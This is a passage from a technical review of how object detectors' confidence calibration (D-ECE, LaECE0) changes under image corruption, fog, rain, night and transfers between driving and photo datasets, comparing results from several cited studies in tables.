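Both measures average over classes or boxes, which could hide a change. Kuzucu and colleagues therefore also report LaACE0, which averages the absolute difference between each box's confidence and its IoU. If two boxes both score 0.5 and have IoUs of 0.9 and 0.1, their errors cancel in LaECE0 but give a LaACE0 of 0.4. For Deformable DETR, LaACE0 rose from 27.1 to 28.7 on COCO and fell slightly on Cityscapes, from 26.0 to 25.6. So cancellation within bins does not explain why the calibration error changed so little.

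The choice of detector affects calibration much more than corruption does. On clean COCO images, LaECE0 ranged from 10.6 to 34.4 across the study's 14 detectors. Faster R-CNN had a LaECE0 of 27.0 on clean images, nearly twice that of Deformable DETR on corrupted images.

Good calibration on clean images did not always carry over to corrupted ones, which agrees with what Ovadia and colleagues found for classifiers. TCD, a training loss that Munir and colleagues introduced in 2022, penalises gaps between confidence and correctness. It lowered Deformable DETR's LaECE0 from 20.3 to 16.8 on clean Cityscapes images, but on corrupted ones the detector trained with TCD had a LaECE0 of 23.2, against 21.4 with ordinary training. Two later training methods, BPC and Cal-DETR, also gave higher calibration errors than ordinary training on corrupted Cityscapes, although Cal-DETR did slightly better on corrupted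 COCO.

The small rises under these software corruptions were not seen on all kinds of shifted images. In the same study, Deformable DETR's LaECE0 fell in simulated fog but rose further, to 16.4, on photographs from Objects365.

### D-ECE on CorCOCO

Papers that use CorCOCO, the set with random corruptions at random severities, usually report D-ECE. Kuzucu and colleagues explain that these papers typically compute D-ECE on boxes scoring above 0.3, but AP on the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image. The D-ECE and AP in the same table row are therefore computed on different sets of boxes.

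The lowest scores are left out because thousands of false boxes with scores near zero would pull D-ECE towards zero, however badly calibrated the other scores were. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that a detector's low-confidence boxes cluster near zero. A false box with a score of 0.02 adds a gap of only 0.02 between confidence and precision.

The next table gives results for ordinary detectors trained on COCO. The first three rows come from Munir and colleagues' Cal-DETR paper (2023). The two FCOS rows come from the supplements to *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023) and to the same group's 2022 paper on domain shift.

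| Detector | D-ECE, COCO | D-ECE, CorCOCO | AP50, COCO | AP50, CorCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 12.8 | 10.8 | 62.9 | 35.8 |
| DINO | 15.5 | 13.2 | 66.6 | 39.2 |
| UP-DETR | 25.5 | 27.5 | 57.3 | 32.5 |
| FCOS (2023) | 22.0 | 24.7 | 57.2 | 32.1 |
| FCOS (2022) | 24.0 | 23.3 | 50.5 | 27.9 |

AP50 fell by more than 40% in every row, but D-ECE fell in three rows and rose in two. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* reports identical values for Deformable DETR, so they probably come from the same run and don't independently confirm the result. Pathiraja and colleagues also test on CorCOCO, but their D-ECE bins divide boxes by position and size as well as score, so their values aren't comparable with those in this table.

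D-ECE fell by 0.7 in the 2022 FCOS result but rose by 2.7 in the other. The detectors differ in accuracy even on clean images, and the 2022 test drew from 19 kinds of corruption. Chance may also contribute. When Munir and colleagues trained a detector with their BPC loss three times on part of Sim10k, changing only the random seed, its D-ECE was 9.0, 9.1 and 8.6. The fall of 0.7 is not much larger than that spread of 0.5, but the rise of 2.7 is harder to attribute to the seed.

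### Why the same detector can look better or worse

Deformable DETR's calibration error rose on COCO-C in one study and fell on CorCOCO in another. Its AP on clean COCO images was almost the same in both (44.1 and 44.0), so the opposite results probably come from differences in the tests.

One difference is that CorCOCO mixes corruptions, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If c runs over the corruptions in a mixed set, and N_c of the N boxes come from images with corruption c, then

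$$\text{D-ECE}_{\text{mixed}} \le \sum_{c} \frac{N_c}{N}\,\text{D-ECE}_c$$

The mixed figure can be lower than the average of the separate ones but never higher, because overconfidence under one corruption can cancel underconfidence under another in the same bin. The two are equal only if no bin contains both. Kuzucu and colleagues avoid this cancellation by calculating the error for each combination before averaging.

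The weights N_c/N also matter. If heavy noise pushes most scores below 0.3, the noisy images contribute few boxes and hardly affect D-ECE, even though they account for much of the lost accuracy. Kuzucu and colleagues' average gives each of the 45 combinations the same weight, however few boxes remain.

The threshold can change the result even on clean images. Kuzucu and colleagues compared five detectors on COCO and found that RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE at a threshold of 0.3 and the best at 0.7. Deformable DETR's D-ECE was 12.8 at 0.3 and 15.0 at its per-class operating thresholds. That difference of 2.2 is as large as the change that corruption caused on CorCOCO.

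Finally, a corruption can make correct boxes looser without pushing their IoU below 0.5. This leaves D-ECE unchanged but lowers the average IoU that LaECE0 compares with confidence. The two measures can differ widely. On clean test images, the Cityscapes detector had a D-ECE of 3.2, which is very good, but a LaECE0 of 20.3.

These studies differ in the measure, the threshold, the severities and the averaging method, so they can't show which difference reversed the result. To find out, someone would have to compute both measures on the same saved set of boxes.

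### Do the scores become too high or too low?

D-ECE and LaECE0 don't show whether a detector is overconfident or underconfident. Miscalibrated classifiers are usually overconfident, and *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that this can become more visible on corrupted images. Miscalibrated detectors are less consistently overconfident.

On clean COCO images, Deformable DETR's scores seem to be too low compared with its precision. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted a calibrator to make the scores match precision, D-ECE fell from 12.8 to 0.9, but LaECE rose from 13.2 to 16.3. LaECE's target is precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes, which is always lower than precision. If the original scores had been above precision, lowering them to precision would also have moved them closer to this target, and LaECE should have fallen. It rose, so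 the calibrator must mostly have raised the scores.

This would explain why Deformable DETR's D-ECE improved on CorCOCO. Its scores were too low to begin with, so when corruption makes more boxes with a given score wrong, precision falls towards that score and the calibration error shrinks, even though the detector has become worse. UP-DETR was heavily overconfident in Kuzucu and colleagues' tests on clean images, so the same fall in precision widens the gap between its scores and its precision. Its D-ECE rose from 25.5 to 27.5 in Munir and colleagues' test, though the two groups used differently trained versions.

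On this reading, corruption pushes both detectors towards overconfidence, so D-ECE falls if a detector starts out underconfident and rises if it starts out overconfident. This is inferred from averages, and measuring the signed calibration error for each corruption would test it directly.

### Which corruptions do the most harm?

Noise reduces accuracy the most, but the published breakdowns of calibration error omit it. In the supplement to the Cal-DETR paper, Munir and colleagues chart results for Deformable DETR on COCO images with five corruptions at one fixed severity: defocus blur, reduced contrast, pixelation, brightness and frost. The supplement to *Bridging Precision and Confidence* has a similar chart for the same five at severity 2. The axis on both charts ends at 14, so none of the five can have raised D-ECE much above the clean value of 12.8.

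In the supplement to their 2022 paper, Munir and colleagues added the standard software fog to COCO images at one severity. FCOS's AP50 fell from 50.5 to 37.6, and its calibration error (D-ECE) fell from 24.0 to 22.2. A mixture of random corruptions reduced accuracy more but lowered D-ECE only to 23.3. Because the mixture pools many kinds of image, these figures don't rank fog against any other single corruption.

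These tests cover blur, digital and weather corruptions at mild or moderate strength. Noise left *GIFT*'s plain Faster R-CNN with almost no accuracy on Cityscapes-C. A detector returns very few correct boxes under noise, so the scores of the remaining boxes matter more than they do under mild pixelation. An average over all the corruptions doesn't show how high those scores are.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

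A result closer to the classification pattern comes from camouflaged-object detection, where a network marks the pixels of an object that blends into its background. *COD10K-C* (2026) tested four such networks on corrupted images. The ECE of SINet-v2, the best calibrated on clean images, rose by about 60%, from 0.024 to 0.039. The ECE of RobustCODLite, which has an extra output for estimating uncertainty, rose from 0.029 to 0.035. RobustCODLite was therefore better calibrated than SINet-v2 on corrupted images, so the ranking again differed from the one on clean images.

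These networks assign a probability to every pixel, including the pixels of objects they fail to find. A missed object therefore counts towards their calibration error, as a misclassified image does for a classifier. D-ECE leaves out missed objects, so the larger relative rise does not mean that box detectors behave the same way.

Researchers still disagree on how to measure miscalibration. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of tiny people in infrared drone images, repeats several of Kuzucu and colleagues' objections to pairing D-ECE with AP. It adds that pooling all detections can distort how much calibration appears to worsen. This concern also applies to CorCOCO, where images with many surviving boxes dominate the average.

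Small modern detectors have been well calibrated outside COCO. In Mahin and colleagues' (2026) real-weather tests, the YOLO detectors' calibration error never exceeded 0.03, even in bad weather.

Open-vocabulary detectors such as Grounding DINO, which are not limited to a fixed list of classes, are about as well calibrated as ordinary detectors on clean images. Kuzucu and colleagues measured a LaECE0 of 13.0 for GLIP and 13.8 for Grounding DINO on clean COCO images, close to Deformable DETR's 12.7, although both were much more accurate than Deformable DETR. They report results for these two detectors only on clean images. Grounding DINO is far less accurate on COCO-C than on clean images, but we can infer little about its confidence scores from that drop, because the ordinary detectors above lost a similar share of their accuracy while some of their calibration errors rose and others fell.

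## What happens to confidence in fog, rain, snow and at night?

Fog is the easiest weather to study because Foggy Cityscapes shows the same streets with and without fog, using the same labels. Studying rain, snow and darkness mostly requires new photographs, taken in different places with different cameras.

### Simulated fog on Cityscapes

In 2022, Munir and colleagues trained FCOS on clear Cityscapes images and tested it in the thickest simulated fog. Its AP50 fell from 44.9 to 20.4, and its calibration error (D-ECE) rose from 15.1 to 18.4. In 2024, Kuzucu and colleagues found that Deformable DETR also became much less accurate, with its LRP error rising from 57.2 to 69.4, but its calibration error (LaECE0) fell from 20.3 to 18.5.

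The choice of detector does not explain the disagreement. The 2023 Cal-DETR paper by Munir and colleagues also tested Deformable DETR in severe fog, and the detector's D-ECE rose from 13.8 to 19.5 and its AP50 fell from 49.5 to 29.3.

The two tests of Deformable DETR differ in how the model was trained and how calibration was measured. Kuzucu and colleagues trained it for longer on larger images, which lowered D-ECE on clear images by 10.9. That is almost twice the rise that fog caused in the 2023 test, so the training schedule can affect D-ECE more than fog does.

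LaACE0 also fell, from 26.0 to 22.3, so the fall in LaECE0 does not come from errors cancelling within bins. Fog may have lowered both by hiding distant objects, which leaves more of the boxes on nearby objects that are easier to outline. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, note that calibration errors of this type ignore missed objects, so a detector can lower them by discarding nearly all its predictions.

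Both groups also tested ways to improve calibration. The table shows their results for Deformable DETR, with D-ECE from the 2023 paper and LaECE0 from Kuzucu and colleagues. MDCA and MbLS are training losses designed for image classifiers. The last three rows are post-hoc calibrators. Platt scaling fits a scale and a shift to the raw scores, and isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls as the raw score rises.

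| Method | D-ECE, clear | D-ECE, fog | LaECE0, clear | LaECE0, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.8 | 19.5 | 20.3 | 18.5 |
| TCD | 11.9 | 14.3 | 16.8 | 24.4 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.4 | 11.9 | 21.3 | 20.0 |
| BPC | – | – | 23.8 | 24.7 |
| MDCA | 13.4 | 17.1 | – | – |
| MbLS | 12.1 | 20.0 | – | – |
| Temperature scaling | 12.6 | 14.6 | – | – |
| Platt scaling | – | – | 9.6 | 11.3 |
| Isotonic regression | – | – | 9.0 | 10.0 |

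In fog, D-ECE rose in every row, by 2.0 to 7.9, while LaECE0 rose in four rows and fell in two. Results for one detector carry over poorly to another, as those for TCD show. Training with TCD raised Deformable DETR's LaECE0 in fog well above the level with ordinary training, but when Munir and colleagues trained FCOS with TCD in 2022, its D-ECE fell from 9.4 on clear images to 5.5 in fog. FCOS's AP50 still fell by more than half, from 48.3 to 22.4.

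Temperature scaling was just as inconsistent. It improved calibration for Deformable DETR but worsened it for FCOS, raising its D-ECE to 25.3 in clear weather and 22.7 in fog.

### Five detectors in real bad weather

The most detailed test on real photographs is a 2026 study by Mahin and colleagues. They trained YOLOv8n, YOLOv8m, YOLO11m, Faster R-CNN and DETR for 100 epochs each to detect cars, buses, trucks and people in 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They then tested the detectors on 3,563 other clear BDD100K images and, without adaptation, on ACDC's Swiss photographs.

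The table shows each detector's AP50 in clear weather and the share of it that the detector lost in each condition.

| Detector | Clear AP50 | Fog | Snow | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0% | 24% | 29% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0% | 23% | 25% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0% | 16% | 19% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.280 | 3% | 24% | 35% | 63% |

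Mahin and colleagues count any gain as a loss of zero. Faster R-CNN's AP50 actually rose in fog, to 0.600.

Some of these figures depend on very few objects. AP50 is averaged over the four classes, so buses and trucks account for half of the average, but the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. The five detectors lost between 73% and 91% of their AP50 on these two classes at night. They lost between 22% and 34% on the 2,000 cars, and between 35% and 49% on the 829 people. Detection got worse at night for all four classes, but the overall loss of 50% to 63% exaggerates the drop for cars and people, the most common objects.

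YOLOv8n shows no loss of average AP50 in fog because its AP50 for buses rose from 0.54 to 0.66, but the fog images contain only 23 buses. Without buses, its average falls by about 5%. All five detectors lost between 9% and 13% of their AP50 on people in fog.

The next table gives the calibration error.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Snow | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
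| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.237 | 0.284 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.539 | 0.548 | 0.579 |

In all four conditions, calibration error rose for Faster R-CNN and DETR and fell slightly for the three YOLO detectors. Faster R-CNN nevertheless kept the largest share of its accuracy, 80% on average, compared with about 74% for the YOLO detectors. The detector that best maintains its accuracy can therefore still have confidence scores that become less reliable.

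At night YOLOv8n found only 25% of the people, compared with 45% in clear weather. Its calibration error still fell, partly because the error is calculated only from the boxes the detector produces, and a missed person has no box. The YOLO results therefore don't show that these detectors work well in the dark.

### Did confidence fall at all?

The same paper's precision and recall figures can be used to estimate whether the scores were too high or too low. For each class, recall times the number of objects gives the number of correct boxes, and dividing that by precision gives the total number of boxes. After summing these counts over the four classes, about 40% of DETR's boxes were correct in clear weather and about 19% at night.

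Most of DETR's calibration error at night must come from overconfidence. Only 19% of its boxes were correct, so underconfidence could account for at most 0.19 of the 0.579 error.

If a detector is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its precision plus its calibration error. The table applies this to the largest rise for each of the two detectors.

| Detector and condition | Precision | Calibration error | Estimated average confidence |
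|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, clear | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| DETR, night | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN, clear | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Faster R-CNN, rain | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.55 |

By this estimate, confidence fell in bad conditions, but by much less than precision. At night, DETR's precision fell by 0.20 and its confidence by 0.06. The estimate assumes that Mahin and colleagues measured precision and calibration on the same boxes, which they do not state.

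DETR makes hundreds of predictions for each image. Park and colleagues explain that its training favours giving one prediction per object a well-calibrated score and pushing the scores of the others towards zero, even when their boxes fit the object well. They add that the difference between these scores shrinks when the model's uncertainty about the object is high. In the dark, more of the duplicates could therefore score high enough to count as false boxes.

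### How far the real-weather results can be trusted

Mahin and colleagues trained each detector once, with a single random seed, so their results do not show how much calibration error varies between training runs. The YOLO detectors' calibration error fell by at most 0.008, so it is safer to say that it stayed about the same. The rises of 0.14 for DETR and 0.08 for Faster R-CNN are much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

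The paper doesn't report how many bins it used to calculate calibration error or the minimum score a box needed to be included. This matters most for the comparison between detectors. If the YOLO results include thousands of boxes with scores near zero, a higher minimum score might make their calibration look much worse.

Even in clear weather, DETR's AP50 was less than half of YOLOv8n's. All five detectors were trained with the same learning rate, which may not have suited DETR. A better-trained DETR might have had a much lower calibration error, as Deformable DETR did on Cityscapes.

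The calibration error pools the boxes from all classes, so the rare classes that distort AP50 have little influence on it. Cars and people make up 97% of the labelled objects at night. The pooled error could therefore be low even if the scores for buses and trucks are very poor. Deshmukh and colleagues note that miscalibration on new data can vary by class, object size and image region.

The rain results may also include images that don't show rain, since Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rain images and ACDC has only about 1,000.

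The biggest limitation is the lack of a test on clear ACDC images. Comparing clear BDD100K images with foggy ACDC images mixes the effect of fog with those of Swiss roads, another camera and different labels. DETR's calibration error was at least 0.09 higher in all four conditions than in clear weather, even in fog, where its AP50 hardly changed. Much of that rise may come from the change of dataset. Calibration error differed less between the four conditions, by at most 0.05 for both DETR and Faster R-CNN.

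Calibration can worsen without a loss of AP50, as it did for Faster R-CNN on cars in fog. The detector found 83% of the cars, up from 81% in clear weather, and its AP50 for cars stayed at 0.76. But the share of its car boxes that were correct fell from 48% to 35%. Extra false boxes barely reduce AP50 if they score lower than most of the correct ones, but they lower precision and so widen the gap between precision and confidence. Some of the boxes counted as false may be on real cars that ACDC's annotators did not label.

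### Which conditions do the most harm?

*Improving Single Domain-Generalized Object Detection* (2024) offers a better comparison of day and night, because its day and night images both come from BDD100K. The researchers trained Faster R-CNN on sunny daytime images and tested it on 26,158 clear night images and three smaller sets of rainy or foggy images. The rainy images are BDD100K images with rain added by software, and the foggy images come from other datasets, including Foggy Cityscapes.

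The table also shows a second version of the detector. Its training included altered copies of the images and penalised the detector for predicting different classes or boxes for an original and its copy. The researchers call this alignment.

| Test images | AP50, ordinary | D-ECE, ordinary | AP50, with alignment | D-ECE, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 51.8 | not reported | 52.8 | not reported |
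| Foggy day | 33.1 | 25.8 | 37.2 | 20.6 |
| Clear night | 38.9 | 27.9 | 42.5 | 15.8 |
| Rain at dusk | 30.0 | 29.3 | 38.1 | 24.9 |
| Rain at night | 15.7 | 31.5 | 24.1 | 29.3 |

The ordinary detector lost 25% of its AP50 on clear nights, half as much as Mahin and colleagues' Faster R-CNN lost on ACDC's night images. The two studies use different classes and versions of the detector, but the gap suggests that darkness does not explain all of the loss on ACDC.

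Rain at night was the worst condition for both accuracy and calibration, but the other conditions rank differently on the two measures. For example, the ordinary detector was less accurate in fog than on clear nights, but its D-ECE was lower in fog. The results do not include a D-ECE for sunny days, so they cannot show how much bad weather worsened calibration.

Altering the training images without penalising inconsistent predictions raised AP50 in all four conditions, but it also raised D-ECE in three of them (from 31.5 to 33.0 for rain at night). Adding the alignment penalty brought D-ECE below its original level in all four, though it helped far more on clear nights than on rainy ones. The reliability diagrams suggest that it did so by reducing overconfidence.

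In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors that predict three-dimensional boxes under simulated bad conditions. One, PETR, uses images from six cameras, and the other uses lidar. A box counts as correct if its centre is close enough to a real object's centre, so the D-ECE values are not comparable with those above. Averaged over all corruptions and three severities, D-ECE rose from 8.6 to 13.0 for the camera detector and from 15.5 to 22.5 for the lidar detector.

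The separate results for each condition all use scores corrected with post-hoc calibrators fitted on unaltered data. The table shows D-ECE after isotonic regression, fitted separately for each class.

| Simulated condition | Camera detector | Lidar detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Fog | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Snow | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| Darkness | 8.4 | – |
| Excess brightness | 9.1 | – |

Fog again did the least harm of the weather and light conditions. Excess brightness, which can occur at the end of a tunnel or in low sun, did slightly more harm than darkness. The ranking depends partly on how strong the researchers made each effect, since their snow and fog may not be equally severe.

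Across these studies, darkness and rain tend to harm calibration more than fog does, but fog's effect depends on its thickness. ACDC's fog reduced the AP50 of Mahin and colleagues' detectors by at most 3%, while the thickest fog in Foggy Cityscapes reduced FCOS's by 55%. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* tested a detector on DAWN's web photographs. Fog was the condition in which a single confidence threshold for all weather let the detector miss too many objects, while separate thresholds kept the misses within the limit.

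## What happens when a detector moves to another city, camera or dataset?

Mahin and colleagues used real bad-weather photographs from another country and another camera, so weather was only one of several changes. In cross-dataset tests, researchers study that kind of move directly by training a detector on one dataset and testing it on another, often using only daylight images. Accuracy usually falls substantially, but calibration error rises in some of these tests and falls in others.

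### Transfers between street-scene datasets

In 2022, Munir and colleagues trained separate FCOS detectors on Cityscapes, KITTI and Sim10k (video-game images), and separate Faster R-CNN detectors on Cityscapes and Sim10k. They tested each detector on held-out images from its own dataset and then on another dataset. The detectors trained on Cityscapes had to detect several classes in BDD100K's daylight images, while those trained on KITTI and Sim10k had to detect only cars.

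| Detector | Trained on | Moved to | D-ECE, own data | D-ECE, new data | AP50, own data | AP50, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Cityscapes | BDD100K | 15.1 | 19.5 | 44.9 | 19.5 |
| FCOS | Sim10k | Cityscapes | 16.1 | 12.2 | 79.2 | 37.6 |
| FCOS | KITTI | Cityscapes | 15.1 | 13.0 | 94.1 | 37.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | Cityscapes | BDD100K | 16.2 | 16.3 | 38.3 | 23.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Sim10k | Cityscapes | 23.7 | 13.9 | 66.2 | 33.9 |

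FCOS lost more than half of its AP50 in all three transfers. Its calibration error (D-ECE) rose on BDD100K but fell in both car-only transfers. Faster R-CNN's error hardly changed on BDD100K and fell by 9.8 between Sim10k and Cityscapes.

The size of the accuracy loss does not reliably predict the calibration error. The Faster R-CNN trained on Cityscapes had almost the same AP50 in simulated fog (22.7) as on BDD100K (23.3), but its D-ECE was 8.4 in fog and 16.3 on BDD100K. For FCOS, AP50 was similar under the two shifts, and so was D-ECE.

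D-ECE would fall if the scores started out below precision and precision dropped towards them, as may have happened on CorCOCO. It would also fall if overconfident scores dropped faster than precision. The published averages do not show which happened. Class-by-class reliability diagrams in the same paper show that FCOS was both overconfident and underconfident in tests with several classes, so the detector as a whole may not be miscalibrated in a single direction.

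D-ECE also does not count missed objects, which can be the main problem after a move. Taylor and colleagues point out that a Faster R-CNN trained on nuImages and tested on BDD100K erred mostly by missing objects.

The detector in *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) uses features from an image generator. In tests on new datasets, its D-ECE was 8.5 for BDD100K, 8.7 for Cityscapes and 5.5 for Clipart, a collection of drawings. It was better calibrated than a Faster R-CNN on all three. These errors were measured only after the move, so they do not show whether the move made calibration better or worse.

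### Comparison with a detector trained on the new dataset

The table above compares one detector on two sets of images, and one set may be harder than the other. Keeping the test images fixed and changing the training data avoids this problem. *Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2021) does this with FCOS detectors tested on Cityscapes. The detector trained on Sim10k had a calibration error of 0.25 and an AP50 of 38.0 for cars, while the one trained on Cityscapes had a calibration error of 0.10 and an AP50 of 69.7.

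By this comparison, training on game images made calibration much worse. The 2022 results suggest the opposite, since the Sim10k detector's calibration error was lower on Cityscapes than on Sim10k. Both findings could be true, because a detector trained on Sim10k can be better calibrated on Cityscapes than on Sim10k and still be less well calibrated than one trained on Cityscapes.

But the two papers also report different calibration errors for the transferred detector: 0.25 in 2021 and 0.122 (12.2 on a 0–100 scale) in 2022. Its accuracy was almost the same in both, and both used an IoU cut-off of 0.5. The studies may have included different boxes or used different versions of the calibration score, so it is unsafe to subtract a figure in one paper from a figure in the other.

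The 2022 paper includes an FCOS detector trained and tested on Cityscapes. Its D-ECE of 15.1 is higher than that of either transferred detector, but it had to recognise several classes rather than only cars, as the transferred detectors did.

Making a detector more accurate on the new dataset doesn't necessarily improve its calibration. Domain adaptation methods continue training with unlabelled images from the new dataset, either to make the features of the two datasets more alike or to learn from the detector's own predictions. Munir and colleagues (2022) tested three such methods on the shift from Sim10k to Cityscapes.

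| Detector | Adaptation method | AP50 | D-ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | None | 37.6 | 12.2 |
| FCOS | EPM | 46.7 | 16.0 |
| FCOS | SSAL (self-training part) | 49.5 | 13.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | None | 33.9 | 13.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | SWDA | 40.9 | 14.6 |

All three methods raised both accuracy and D-ECE, though SWDA raised D-ECE only slightly. This fits a warning from Deshmukh and colleagues that calibration can get worse even when a method successfully aligns the features. In the 2021 study, however, calibration error fell as adaptation went on.

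### From BDD100K to KITTI and Lyft

In *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020) built and tested eight probabilistic versions of RetinaNet, a one-stage detector. A probabilistic detector expresses its uncertainty as a probability for each class and an estimate of how far off each box's coordinates may be.

They trained every version on BDD100K, then tested it on BDD100K's validation images, 7,481 KITTI images and 5,000 images from Lyft, a driving dataset recorded in Palo Alto, California. They compared only cars and people, the two classes defined the same way in all three datasets.

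An ordinary RetinaNet trained on North American roads (BDD100K) had an AP of 40.6 on that dataset, 37.1 on KITTI, recorded in Germany, and 5.3 on Lyft, recorded in California. It kept 91% of its AP on KITTI and 13% on Lyft, and the probabilistic versions followed the same pattern.

Geographic distance doesn't explain this. The Lyft images lack exposure compensation, and about 60% of their pixels are close to pure white. KITTI's brightness distribution is much closer to BDD100K's than Lyft's is. People also drew BDD100K's boxes directly on the images, while Feng and colleagues made the Lyft boxes by projecting three-dimensional boxes onto the images.

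The paper assesses the class probabilities with three measures and charts the results without giving exact values. Lower is better for all three. The table shows how each changed compared with BDD100K.

| Measure | What it measures | KITTI | Lyft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | How little probability the detector gives to the true class of correctly detected objects | Fell | Rose |
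| Minimum uncertainty error | How often the best cut-off on uncertainty confuses correct and false boxes | Fell | Rose |
| Marginal calibration error | How far the probabilities of all classes are from the observed frequencies | Rose | Rose |

On KITTI, the detectors gave higher probabilities to the right class and separated correct boxes from false ones better, but they were worse calibrated. The negative log-likelihood cannot show this because it is computed only on correct boxes. If the probability of the true class rises from 0.7 to 0.9 on every correct box, the negative log-likelihood falls from 0.36 to 0.11, regardless of the false boxes' scores.

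Calibration error rose to similar values on KITTI and Lyft, although RetinaNet's AP was seven times as high on KITTI. AP barely fell in the move to KITTI, so an engineer who checked only AP would have missed the rise in calibration error.

The measures of box uncertainty changed little on either dataset. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because they assessed only boxes with an IoU of at least 0.7, which already fitted well. The exceptions were two versions that estimate uncertainty from the spread of several overlapping boxes. Their box calibration error was about 0.04 on BDD100K, as low as the best version's, but on Lyft it was the highest of any version.

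### COCO detectors on other photographs

Kuzucu and colleagues also tested the Deformable DETR from their COCO corruption experiment on 45,000 images from Objects365, another dataset of everyday photographs, which allows a comparison between corruption and a change of dataset.

| Measure | COCO | Corrupted COCO | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP error | 57.3 | 71.5 | 72.0 |
| LaECE0 | 12.7 | 14.6 | 16.4 |
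| LaACE0 | 27.1 | 28.7 | 35.8 |

Changing the dataset and corrupting the images reduced accuracy by about the same amount, but changing the dataset harmed calibration more. LaECE0 rose twice as much under the dataset change as under corruption. LaACE0, the box-by-box version, rose by 8.7 under the dataset change and 1.6 under corruption.

Labelling may explain part of the difference. Corrupted COCO images keep COCO's labels, while different annotators labelled Objects365 under different rules. If a detector draws a confident box around an object that Objects365's annotators did not label or assigned to another class, the box has an IoU of zero and adds a large error. The two datasets differ enough that a calibrator fitted on Objects365 failed to improve D-ECE on COCO.

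Training methods designed to improve calibration did not prevent the rise in calibration error. Of the five methods that Kuzucu and colleagues tested, Cal-DETR had the lowest LaECE0 on COCO, at 11.6, but the highest on Objects365, at 18.8.

A new dataset can also be easier than the old one. In *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layers of COCO-trained DETR and Faster R-CNN models for two smaller tasks, one with giraffes and elephants and the other with ten kinds of object common in traffic. They then tested both detectors on COCO and on OpenImages photographs with the same classes.

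| Task | Detector | AP, COCO | AP, OpenImages | Calibration error, COCO | Calibration error, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | DETR | 0.701 | 0.718 | 0.046 | 0.040 |
| Animals | Faster R-CNN | 0.639 | 0.648 | 0.122 | 0.095 |
| Traffic | DETR | 0.488 | 0.381 | 0.044 | 0.073 |
| Traffic | Faster R-CNN | 0.473 | 0.387 | 0.061 | 0.108 |

Like D-ECE, this calibration error compares probability with precision, but it treats each class separately and gives extra weight to large gaps, so its values cannot be compared with D-ECE values.

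Accuracy and calibration improved for animals on OpenImages, where the animals were about 50% larger and there were fewer in each picture, which made them easier to detect. For traffic, AP fell by about a fifth, and calibration error rose by 66% for DETR and 77% for Faster R-CNN.

Missed objects do not explain the opposite results. Huseljic and colleagues also calculated a calibration error that counts each missed object as a fully confident prediction of "background", and in each of the four cases it moved in the same direction as the error that leaves out missed objects.

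The entropy of the detectors' predictions did not reveal that the traffic images had changed. Entropy is high when a detector spreads its probability over many classes and low when it favours one. Its distribution looked much the same on COCO and OpenImages, even though the probabilities had become less reliable.

### What these transfers mix together

Researchers often call a move between driving datasets a geographic shift, but place is only one of the things that change.

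| What changes | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Road layout, vehicle types and street furniture | The detector meets objects and backgrounds it has not learned |
| Camera | KITTI's wide, low images; Lyft's overexposed ones | Objects have a different size, position or contrast |
| Image style | Sim10k's rendered cars and photographs of real ones | Textures and edges look unfamiliar |
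| Labelling rules | Lyft's projected boxes and BDD100K's drawn ones | The same prediction may count as correct in one dataset and false in the other |
| Class frequencies | Many bicycles in one city and few in another | Classes with poor calibration gain or lose weight |

Changes in place, camera or style affect what the detector predicts. Changes in labelling rules or class frequencies can also alter the measured calibration error, even if the detector's output for any given object stays the same.

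If a detector's box fits the visible outline of a car perfectly but the new dataset's label is 15% wider and 25% taller, as could happen with a projected box, the IoU is 1/(1.15 × 1.25), or just under 0.70. The prediction then counts as correct at a cut-off of 0.5 but false at 0.7. If many labels differ in this way, precision falls sharply at the stricter cut-off and the detector looks badly overconfident.

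D-ECE pools all the classes, so it can change when class frequencies change. Suppose that every box in a bin has a score of 0.8, and that 80% of the car boxes but only 50% of the bicycle boxes are correct. If cars supply 90% of the boxes, precision is 0.77 and the gap is 0.03. In a city where half of the boxes are bicycles, precision is 0.65 and the gap is 0.15, five times as large, although the detector is no worse at either class. LaECE0 gives each class equal weight, so a change in class frequencies alone would not affect it.

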